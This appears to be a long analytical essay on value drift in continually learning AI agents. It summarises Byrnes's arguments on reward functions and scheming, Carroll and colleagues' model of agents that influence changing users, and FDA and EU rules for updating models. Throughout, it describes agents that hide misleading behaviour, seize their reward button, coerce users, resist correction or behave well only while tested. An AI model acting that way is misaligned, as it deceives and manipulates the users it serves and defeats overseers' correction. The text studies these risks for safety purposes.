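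Steven Byrnes expects agents to be impressive and profitable up to some level of ability, and then to become dangerous rather suddenly. This makes his view hard to test, because he too predicts that weaker agents will behave well. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* approached him after finding Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, surprisingly capable and still friendly. Byrnes still expected ruthless superintelligence, which he thinks will come from a qualitatively different kind of AI.

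### When to stop updating an agent's desires

If training pushes an agent's values towards every flaw in its reward function, developers could stop the training at some point. The August post separates learning that changes beliefs, such as hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, from learning that changes desires, such as enjoying a new activity and coming to want to do it again. Developers might turn off the second kind and leave the first running. Byrnes thinks the agent could remain very capable, since much of its ability would come from planning with up-to-date beliefs.

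Updating an agent's desires for ever, as the two-level scheme does, leads to specification gaming, but stopping the updates leads to goal misgeneralisation. Once the updates stop, the agent keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, which may depend on the order of its experiences. Byrnes worries more that those desires will rest on vague concepts. Suppose an agent's values stop changing once it wants "human flourishing", and a new technology then creates options that fit some associations of the phrase and clash with others. A person would consult their moral feelings, but the agent has only the concept, and Byrnes expects it to make surprisingly blatant mistakes.

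A simple time limit on learning doesn't resolve the dilemma. Stopping early often works in ordinary machine learning because a model learns the real pattern before the noise, but Byrnes doubts that an agent learns good motives first. "Don't get caught misleading people" is about as simple as "don't mislead people", and the agent would probably learn it sooner because people get annoyed when they catch the agent misleading them. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong motive.

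He finds a more selective approach in human compassion. On his account, the brain updates its sense of other people's feelings only when those people are present, but keeps using what it has learned when they are absent. This may partly explain why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even though they could get away with it. An agent rewarded only for visible behaviour lacks this protection, because each time it breaks a rule unnoticed and benefits, it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea.

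### Reward function design

In April Byrnes asked Silver and Sutton to write out their reward function in pseudocode, so that others could look for loopholes. By December 2025 he was calling for a field of reward function design, and he published *Reward function design* as a starter pack for it. He had given one reason in August, when he argued that a reward that depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world will lead to a scheming agent, so the reward must also depend on what the agent is thinking. Rewards based on heart rate, sleep or steps don't meet this requirement. Meeting it isn't enough, since a reward for curiosity depends on the agent's thoughts and, in his view, makes matters worse.

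The human brain is the obvious model, but nobody knows exactly how its reward function produces compassion. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers what could go wrong even if somebody managed to copy that function. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence. Or the AI's desires for particular results might, in the long run, overwhelm its desire to behave well.

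### Does every reward have to be unsafe?

The snake-pit argument requires every setting of the weights to be dangerous. Byrnes supports this claim with examples, and he offers to say how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down. This doesn't prove the claim, which a single safe setting would refute.

He grants that rewarding an agent for improving the user's fitness over the next hour might remove its motive to seize control. But he objects that this gives up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. His claim that no setting is safe is therefore more defensible if limited to agents that make long-term plans.

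A reader of the starter pack pointed to another candidate, a method for transforming an AI's goal so that the AI stays useful but lets people shut it down. The reader noted that the method assumes an agent that chooses actions by their causal effects, and works only if the agent actually pursues its reward. If the method works, some safe rewards exist. But it doesn't help the scheme as Byrnes reads it, because no weighting of heart rate and sleep amounts to such a goal.

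His conclusion holds even if a few settings are safe. Users' ratings are supposed to find those settings, but the ratings depend on how the agent behaves. A considerate agent would get the same ratings as one that acts considerately until nobody can stop it, so the ratings would not favour the considerate one.

An agent that never stops learning is also trained on every reward before the final one. Suppose it goes through 26 weekly settings, each with an independent 2% chance of being dangerous. The chance of meeting at least one dangerous setting is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring settings resemble each other, but the danger can still be serious even if most settings are safe.

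The weaker premise also leaves Silver and Sutton more options. They could confine the weights to a range that engineers have examined, or change them only while the agent is too weak to exploit a mistake. If every setting is dangerous, neither precaution makes a capable agent safe. The examples of shakers and sedation make the weaker premise plausible but don't establish the stronger one.

### Silver's and Sutton's answers

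Silver also made the paperclip argument on a Google DeepMind podcast, using people's distress as the signal that would change the reward. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replies that distress signals are one more measurement. An agent rewarded for reducing them can coerce people into hiding their distress, or change people so they no longer feel it. Silver could answer that in a two-level scheme distress only adjusts the weights, so the agent earns nothing directly by suppressing it. This helps with an agent that looks only a short way ahead, but a long-term planner would still have a reason to suppress distress, because distress leads to a correction that the planner would rather avoid.

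Sutton had replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April, and Byrnes answered there in a thread. Sutton also objects more broadly to the fear of AI. In a talk Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether AIs that don't yet exist are really threatening, or whether people are treating them as a hostile "other". Byrnes responds that Sutton is happy to predict what future AI will do when the predictions are hopeful. He adds that Europeans in the Americas could have profited from peaceful trade but profited more from conquest.

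Sutton and Byrnes also differ on whether people should stay in control. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton argued in 2023 that giving advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton thinks calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it for ever through a global dictatorship. Byrnes would rather work out how to make a superintelligence care about people before building one. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes.

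### Objections from readers

One reader suggested that specification gaming could hold back capabilities as well as safety. If agents learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, developers can't build extremely capable ones until they solve the problem, and the solution might also help make the agents safe. Byrnes thinks developers could get by with a much cruder fix, in which a person presses a reward button only when they are sure the work has succeeded. He compares this to controlling someone's supply of an addictive drug. The agent could make its owner a great deal of money, but it would seize the button as soon as it could.

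A reader objected that waiting for human judgement gives up most of the value of automation. The reader and Byrnes traced much of their disagreement to how easily people can check an AI's work. The reader thinks checking is usually much easier than doing. Byrnes agrees for a project whose profits show up in a bank account, but not for alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound.

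Another reader suggested that a supporter of Silver might say alignment is a normal engineering problem, and that developers will have time to iterate before AI can do catastrophic damage. Byrnes answers that nobody will know whether the problem can be solved until somebody solves it, and that if it can't be solved, more research on powerful agents only brings the danger closer.

Another objection is that the agent cannot force anybody to do anything early in training, so it might settle on some odd stand-in for reward and never come to value coercion. Byrnes replies that this is like expecting a chess program that has learned to protect its queen never to discover a queen sacrifice. He also points out that people invented ice cream and video games, which trigger ancient drives in ways that did not exist 100,000 years ago. The chess comparison is more convincing for an agent that can work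 out in advance that coercion brings reward than for one that has to try it to find out, since a failed attempt would probably bring a correction.

In a comment on the August post, a reader questioned the importance of innate drives. The reader argued that most people in history lived alongside slavery without objecting to it, so much of modern morality must come from culture and reasoning. An AI could learn that morality from human writing, and the reader thinks Claude models already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had argued in the post that many of these cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. In his reply, he questioned how well such values would extend to a transformed world. That doubt applies less to a fitness agent built on a language model, which would start with some of those values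 but might lose them over months of rewards for heart rate, sleep and steps.

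## The view that changing users leave no fixed standard to drift from

Silver, Sutton and Byrnes disagree about whether feedback can keep an agent aligned with what its user wants. A third view is that there may be no one thing the user wants. People change their minds over months, and an agent that advises them every day contributes to this. If the agent's objective and the user's wishes have both changed, anyone who calls the result drift has to say which of the user's wishes they are measuring it against.

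*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this view its most developed form. It begins with Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can obey the earlier Alice or the later one, and the choice gets harder if it helped to change her. Suppose it learned in training that soothing Alice's worries brings more satisfaction than nagging her about her diet. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

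### A decision process with a changing user

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward version with five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the user could be in, and a state of mind θ includes anything that affects how the user rates the agent's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which is roughly what a researcher would obtain by asking the user for ratings while they were in that state. The transition function

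T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s with a user in state of mind θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Because the action affects θ′, the agent can change the user as well as the world.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function R_θ the user could come to have. To train an agent on such a problem, developers must choose a function U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ of situations, states of mind and actions, and this choice determines whose ratings count. They still face the choice if they treat the user's state of mind as one more fact about the world, because the single reward function must use somebody's rating of each step. Most people would probably pick the user's rating at the time, but that choice is contestable too.

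A policy influences the user if the user's states of mind develop differently from how they would have if the agent had done nothing. Unintended side effects count as influence. An influence incentive exists when every policy that is optimal under the chosen U influences the user. The definition of influence depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a fitness agent, it could mean that the agent stays silent for a week or that the user never has the app, and these might lead to quite different users.

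### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a recommender system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. The two Bobs rate the system's actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
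| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. He rates the first conspiracy theory by his original standards, so it scores −100. He rates the later ones as a convert, so they score +100 each.

| Steps | Total for never showing them | Total for always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Compared with doing nothing, the first act of influence lowers the total reward by 110 and each later one raises it by 90. It takes two later acts to recover the loss, so influence yields a higher total from the third step onward. Original Bob would score those three steps at −300, the same score converted Bob would give to three steps of being left alone. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, which makes the problem normatively ambiguous.

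Most people will side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues then give a different story with the same payoffs and transitions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she will be tired and object. Many people would side with the energetic Diana, although others would say the trainer should leave her alone when she is tired. If the two cases call for different answers, any rule that uses only the payoffs and transitions will get at least one of them wrong, because it must treat Bob and Diana alike.

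The stories differ in how the person changes and what kind of person they become, and the model leaves out both. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt anyone could write one that includes everything relevant for an assistant with millions of possible conversations.

### Eight possible standards

They compare eight choices of U, most of which correspond to something researchers already use or have proposed. The third column gives the best policy for Bob when the system plans at least three steps ahead, except under myopic reward, where it always plans one step ahead.

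| Objective | Whose ratings count | Best policy for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Always show conspiracies | Rewards turning users into people who give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Always show them | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Never, or always if he starts as a convert | Locks users in, and can make their later selves miserable |
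| Natural-shifts reward | Those the user would have given at each moment without the agent | Never | Gives up on improving the user's natural course, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the agent must leave their development unchanged | Never | Forbids good influence, and often nearly all action |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Never, or always once he is a convert | Misses delayed harm and makes the agent less capable |
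| Privileged reward | Those of one version chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose, and the agent can still push the user away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the user could become | Never | A single objection blocks an action |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward, because the raters judge each answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising for them resembles initial reward. These matches are approximate because the methods pool ratings from many people in many states of mind.

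Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme partly fits two rows of the table. The upper level resembles real-time reward because the user rates the agent according to how they feel at the time. But if the agent uses today's reward weights to plan six months ahead, it evaluates the user's future by the user's present wishes, much as it would under initial reward.

### Why initial wishes can lock a user in

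An agent that judges its actions only by the user's first wishes can still have a reason to change his later ones, even though it gives them no weight. If the system first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he stopped believing them, it would draw him back, because it counts only the ratings he would have given as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not solve the problem, because after months of conspiracy theories he will probably say that he wants more.

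Lock-in can happen without bizarre beliefs. In another hypothetical case, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot encourages these patterns, even though Charlie would have come to question them on his own. The abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues more generally that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

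An example based on the cooking game Overcooked shows how an agent could stop someone from changing without speaking to them. A player can put onions in pots or deliver finished dishes, and enjoys each task more after doing it. At first the player enjoys only delivering dishes. A robot that satisfies those initial preferences as fully as possible would keep the player away from the onions, because handling one would move the player halfway to caring only about onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward would instead keep the player away from the plates, because each dish needs three onions and a player who loves onions therefore has more to enjoy.

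Initial reward can also push users away from the wishes it is meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a user named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant encourages him to become one, and he finds he hates it. By his original standards he should carry on, so the assistant keeps encouraging him even though he now rates every step at −10.

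Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a population, using 1,000 simulated users who each have a personal assistant. Every assistant keeps a model M of its user's values V, and its advice pulls the user towards that model. Circumstances, represented by E, pull the user towards whatever values now suit them:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

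dM/dt = λ(V − M)

α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how quickly the user learns from circumstances, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing them by v(α + λ)/(λw). With their default settings (0.1 for α and λ, 0.05 for w), the lag is 40v, against 20v for a user whom the assistant doesn't influence. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts it to 24v. An assistant that keeps its picture of the user up to date therefore does much less harm, though the lag always grows with α. In simulations of a sudden large change in circumstances, weakly influenced users recovered quickly and strongly influenced ones stayed stuck. They also went on using their assistants, since each assistant still agreed with its user.

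The result assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values and that, at any moment, some set of values best suits the circumstances. The second assumption provides the standard that Carroll and colleagues say is missing. The model shows how harmful lock-in would be if such a standard existed, but it gives no way to determine whether a particular user who has stopped changing is stuck or content.

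### Why current wishes reward influence

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Somebody could defend it even in Bob's case by arguing that if converted Bob really gets +100 from every conspiracy theory, he is much better off than the original Bob with his +10, and perhaps the system should convert him.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add up ratings across time and compare those of different selves. In their example, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the same person rates the two at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer to be left alone, but over ten steps the ratings total 50 if the person is left alone and 185 if the person is influenced nine times and then left alone. The second total is higher because influence raises the person's ratings of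 both options. In the same way, a fitness agent could get more reward by making its user easier to please, against the user's wishes both before and after the change.

Original Bob might exaggerate his objection to prevent his conversion. Over 26 steps, he would have to rate the first conspiracy theory below −2,240. Converted Bob could exaggerate in response, and the two would never settle on a pair of numbers.

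Users' current wishes can also shift within a single conversation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to a language model for up to ten minutes moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with non-interactive AI content. The shift was temporary, so an agent that asks users at the end of a session what they value may record an answer they would not give the next day.

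Final reward, which waits until the end for Bob's considered verdict, makes matters worse. The system gains from converting Bob even if it acts only once, because Bob gives his verdict after the conversion and then rates what happened at +100.

### Long and short planning horizons

The arithmetic in Bob's case is an instance of something more general. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about problems with a finite number of situations, no randomness and two states of mind, where the user starts in θ₀ and an act of influence moves them permanently to θ₁. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

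r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting situation, s₁ is the situation just after the influence, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the user. Then, for a long enough planning horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the user.

By the theorem, a far-sighted enough agent will change the user if it can eventually earn more reward per step from the changed user than it ever could from the unchanged one. The agent gives up a fixed amount of reward to make the change, however large, while the extra reward afterwards keeps growing with the number of steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the reasoning is the same. It also doesn't cover users who become no more rewarding after influence. But if an agent advises someone for years, it seems likely that it could lead them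 to a state of mind that is easier to satisfy than their present one.

Shortening the horizon helps prevent slow forms of influence. An agent that looks three steps ahead cannot discover a plan that takes ten, and it may see too little of a plan's benefit to pursue it. But a short horizon also makes an agent overlook delayed harm. Clickbait gets a click now and erodes the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks only at the next click will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon, however, could make it worthwhile for a recommender to get users addicted.

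There may be no safe length between a short horizon and a long one. In one constructed case, influencing the user gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the user alone gives 1 at every step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested only horizons of 3 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Suppose a recommender chooses only the next video but chooses it by predicted viewing time over the whole session. If its developers repeatedly deploy it, collect the results and retrain it on them, its choices improve each round. With accurate predictions and a stable environment, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would have found. A fitness agent that plans only today's advice, but picks it by its predicted effect on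 fitness in six months, would be similar.

A truly short horizon would also keep that agent from planning for the long term, as Byrnes pointed out, and it might not protect the user's independence. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that people who regularly let an AI do their soul-searching may come to trust their own intuition less, even though each conversation feels empowering and so is likely to earn a good rating.

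### Why unanimous approval often permits only inaction

If no single version of the user has authority, an agent could act only when all of them agree. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of π under θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this group such that no other policy in the group does better for one version of the user without doing worse for another.

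The idea extends a debate about nudges, the small changes that governments and companies make to steer people's choices. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Paul and Sunstein regard a nudge as legitimate if the people nudged think afterwards that they are better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing what people think, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

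Requiring unanimity still allows some influence. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, prefer either career to remaining undecided. The assistant may therefore argue for either one.

In Bob's case, each conspiracy theory lowers the total by original Bob's standards, so he vetoes every policy except inaction. The same is true for Diana, whose tired self can veto every nudge. The test gives a veto to every state of mind the user could reach, including ones that never occur. As an agent becomes more persuasive, it can bring about more states of mind and so faces more vetoes.

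Inaction also favours one version of the user over another. In the fitness example, the user's original priorities favour plan B and the later ones favour plan A. If the user would have followed plan B without the agent, the original self can veto the switch to A. If the user would have followed plan A, the later self can veto B. In both cases, the user keeps the plan they would have followed anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out the personal trainer.

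### Whose standard counts for the fitness agent

Whether a change counts as value drift depends on whether users would endorse it if they saw it, but the definition doesn't specify when to ask them. If the fitness user's priorities have changed along with the reward weights, someone who asks the user in week 0 will call the switch to plan A drift, while someone who asks in week 26 will call it successful adaptation. The switch could also be judged by what the user would have wanted without the agent, but that depends on whether the user would have taken up walking anyway, which nobody can observe.

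All three could still disagree even if they had complete records of the agent's behaviour and the user's ratings. Better measurement would not settle the matter, because Carroll and colleagues already assume that everyone knows all of the user's reward functions and how they change. An engineer who saves a copy of the original agent for comparison has in effect chosen initial reward as the standard, while one who relies on the latest satisfaction survey has chosen something close to final reward.

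Some cases still have a clear answer. If the user gave up sleep because the agent wrongly told them that five hours a night is enough, the change rests on a factual mistake, and the user might well be angry to learn of it. The two-reward example, in which both versions of the person want to be left alone, also has a clear answer. The view is strongest when a well-informed user has come to care about different things and their earlier and later selves disagree.

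### Helping people who change

People do an acceptable job of helping friends, children and patients who are constantly changing, without a theory of which self has authority. Carroll and colleagues make this point themselves, and it leaves them cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might also strike acceptable balances, even if nobody can define the best one. Similarly, people already use voting systems despite proofs that no way of combining voters' preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

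The reply is a good answer to the claim that helping requires a complete theory first, but it is less reassuring about an agent trained to maximise a score. A friend who noticed that Alice was more grateful when they played down her illness would usually have other reasons not to do it, whereas an assistant trained only on her satisfaction has none. A friend also has less time and skill for changing her, and is open to being changed in return. The comparison therefore supports building agents that refrain from some kinds of influence even when it would raise their score.

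In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to spell out such limits. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and object that the unanimity test would often recommend doing nothing. In their framework, an agent pursues its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits. It should not set the user's short-term wants against their deeper values. The user should endorse the course of events in hindsight. The agent should limit how much it changes the user's preferences, avoid making the user's factual beliefs less accurate, and keep the user's options open when it is unsure what they want.

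Looking back means judging by the final self, so a successful manipulator could pass that test, and the other limits have to catch it. The one on how far preferences may move compares the user's expected state of mind under the agent's policy π with that under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

d is a measure of distance. Δ(t) must stay below a cap at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention suits some users badly, such as those with an addiction, and that their five limits are not the only defensible ones. They leave the distance measure, the cap and the budget open, so developers would still make the value judgements, though in a form that other people could inspect and dispute.

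Users could help set them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. The dynamic-reward model cannot directly express such a wish, since its reward functions rate the agent's actions and not changes in the user's state of mind. Even an explicit wish may not settle a case like Alice's, because she chose both the ban on fast food and its removal.

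A cap on changes in preference also doesn't limit changes in behaviour. Suppose the fitness user's priorities would have stayed the same without the agent, but with it they change in step with the reward weights. If the cap allowed the user's weight on steps to move by 0.1, it would take effect in the ninth week, five weeks after the better plan had changed from B to A.

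## The view that agents should be frozen between tested versions

Many of the problems described so far arise because an agent changes while people are relying on it. A developer can avoid this by training an agent, testing it and releasing it with learning switched off. The agent still learns from experience between versions, because records of its use help train a candidate for the next one. The candidate replaces the current version only if it passes the developer's tests.

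The main advantage of freezing an agent is that people use the same version that evaluators tested. Behdin and colleagues reject this view but note in its favour that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, catalogue the ways it fails and establish the limits of its performance. Developers can also run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the advice each gives. If an agent learns every day, its test results start to go out of date as soon as the tests end.

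A gate also makes a change of objective easier to notice. In the 26-week example, small weekly changes in the reward weights switched the fitness agent from plan B (protected sleep) to plan A (long walks). If its developer released a new version every 13 weeks, the switch would show up as a difference between two versions, and the developer could ask users about it before release.

The case for freezing depends on the tests catching value drift. Byrnes fears an agent capable enough to foresee being corrected, and such an agent could behave well during the tests and differently afterwards. Freezing would only stop it from getting better at this between releases.

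### How laboratories release models

Most large language models are already frozen between releases. Behdin and colleagues say that, as of mid-2026, most providers train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months, whereas Cursor Tab learns from live use. The podcaster Dwarkesh also says, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, that laboratories fail to put what their models learn in use back into the weights. Neither source covers the laboratories individually, so Cursor may not be the only exception.

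Dwarkesh attributes this practice to laboratories' training strategy rather than to safety. They are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills, and that a model can pick up the rest from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. If a window could hold six months of work, the model might learn a job without any change to its weights.

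That bet complicates the safety case, because an agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. Suppose the fitness agent keeps notes on its user, and the notes fill up with praise for long walks. It may start to recommend plan A even though its weights have not changed since testing. Evaluators who tested it only with empty notes would have missed this, so they would also need to test it with months of realistic notes, or the developer would have to limit what it can store.

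Dwarkesh objects that freezing wastes the most valuable experience, because a model's real mistakes and the ways organisations use it only become clear after release. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users but does little to improve the model.

A defender can answer that a gate only delays this learning, since developers can save the records and train the next version on them. This answer works well for lessons that apply to many users, such as a common error in reading heart-rate data. It is weaker for a user who injures a knee in week 2 and recovers by week 10, because a version released in week 13 would come too late. Old records are also less useful for training methods like Cursor's, which need data from the current policy.

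### Change plans for medical software

Medical regulators have dealt with this problem for years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which cannot change after approval, and reviewed later updates separately. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that locking an algorithm gives up one of the main attractions of machine learning, the ability to improve as data accumulate.

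In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer describes future changes in the plan when it first applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these parts.

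Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should state in the protocol where new data will come from, what will trigger retraining, which tests a new version must pass and how users will hear about it. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version. They should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If it fails for a reason they can't resolve, they record the failure and don't release it. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for rolling back to an earlier version.

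The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. A plan can let a device adapt differently to each hospital or patient if the plan describes the conditions for doing so. This approach is less strict than freezing every version, but it still requires someone to decide in advance what may change and how to test it.

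In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may release a retrained version that raises fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. But if retraining also enables the monitor to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

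The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks medical device law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has comparable rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must pass a conformity assessment, and another after any substantial modification. According to *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the AI Act's preamble, treats a system whose intended purpose changes as a new system.

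Another provision, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, deals directly with learning in use. It requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's future inputs. A fitness agent that recommended mostly walks, and so collected mostly ratings of walks, might create this kind of feedback loop. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that changes what its user wants, since its advice might not be biased in the ordinary sense. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, which the European Commission's *Recital 155* calls key to handling risks from systems that continue to learn.

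None of these high-risk rules applies yet, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. A fitness agent sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk.

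### How a chain of approved versions can drift

Testing each new version can still let an agent drift if the version only has to be nearly as good as the last. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep. A new drug passes a trial despite being slightly worse than the existing one, then becomes the standard for the next trial.

Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). A new version f′ was an acceptable replacement for version f if

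m_k(f′) ≥ m_k(f) − ε for every measure k, and m_k(f′) > m_k(f) for at least one.

Here m_k is a version's score on measure k, and ε is the permitted loss, set at 0.05. In one simulation, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, with the measures switching roles each time. Each proposal was within the permitted loss compared with the version before it, but every two updates would lower both measures by 0.0125, or by 0.125 after 20 updates. When the gate compared proposals only with the last approved version, quality consistently declined. Requiring each proposal to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far limited the decline.

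Comparing new versions only with the original doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation, proposals first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. This policy produced the most errors and the lowest average performance there, because it allowed the software to lose its earlier gains. The FDA recommends comparing with both the original and the last version, which helps, but software that had improved from 0.80 to 0.90 could still slip back towards 0.80 in small steps, with each version slightly worse than the last and still better than the original. A comparison with the version that scored 0.90 would reveal this.

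The fitness agent could drift in the same way if it could choose plans between B and A. If developers split the move from B to A into six equal changes, each release would gain 0.05 on steps, lose 0.05 on sleep and lose less than 0.02 on heart-rate health. With a release every four weeks and a permitted loss of 0.05, a gate that compared each release only with the previous one would let the agent move from B to A in 24 weeks. A gate that also compared each release with the original would block the second change, because sleep would then be 0.10 below its original score.

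### Decay between releases

The usual objection to a frozen agent is that its performance declines as the world changes. Feng (2020) notes in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* that medical software can become less accurate as hospitals change their practices and treat different patients. Behdin and colleagues describe the result as a sawtooth, in which performance falls until somebody retrains the agent, then jumps back up and starts falling again.

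Releasing new versions more often reduces the performance lost while an agent is frozen, but it also gives bad versions more chances to pass testing. If performance falls at a steady rate between releases, halving the time between them halves the average loss and doubles the number of tests. Suppose every candidate is bad and each test independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving one. With two tests in half a year, the chance of approving at least one bad version is about 10%. With 26 weekly tests, it is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

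Feng and colleagues control this with an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and the gate regains that part after a set number of later periods. Otherwise, the budget would shrink until the gate could hardly approve any candidate, however good. A developer who wants both frequent releases and few mistakes therefore needs stronger evidence for each release, which usually means data from more users.

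Feng suggests another answer, which is to let the software decline to make a prediction. Each refusal has a fixed cost δ, perhaps the cost of asking a doctor instead. The approval method learns from monitoring data how quickly to trust new versions, and how often to refuse. If R_t is the expected loss in period t, including the cost of refusals, the method aims to guarantee that over T periods

(1/T) Σ R_t ≤ δ + ε

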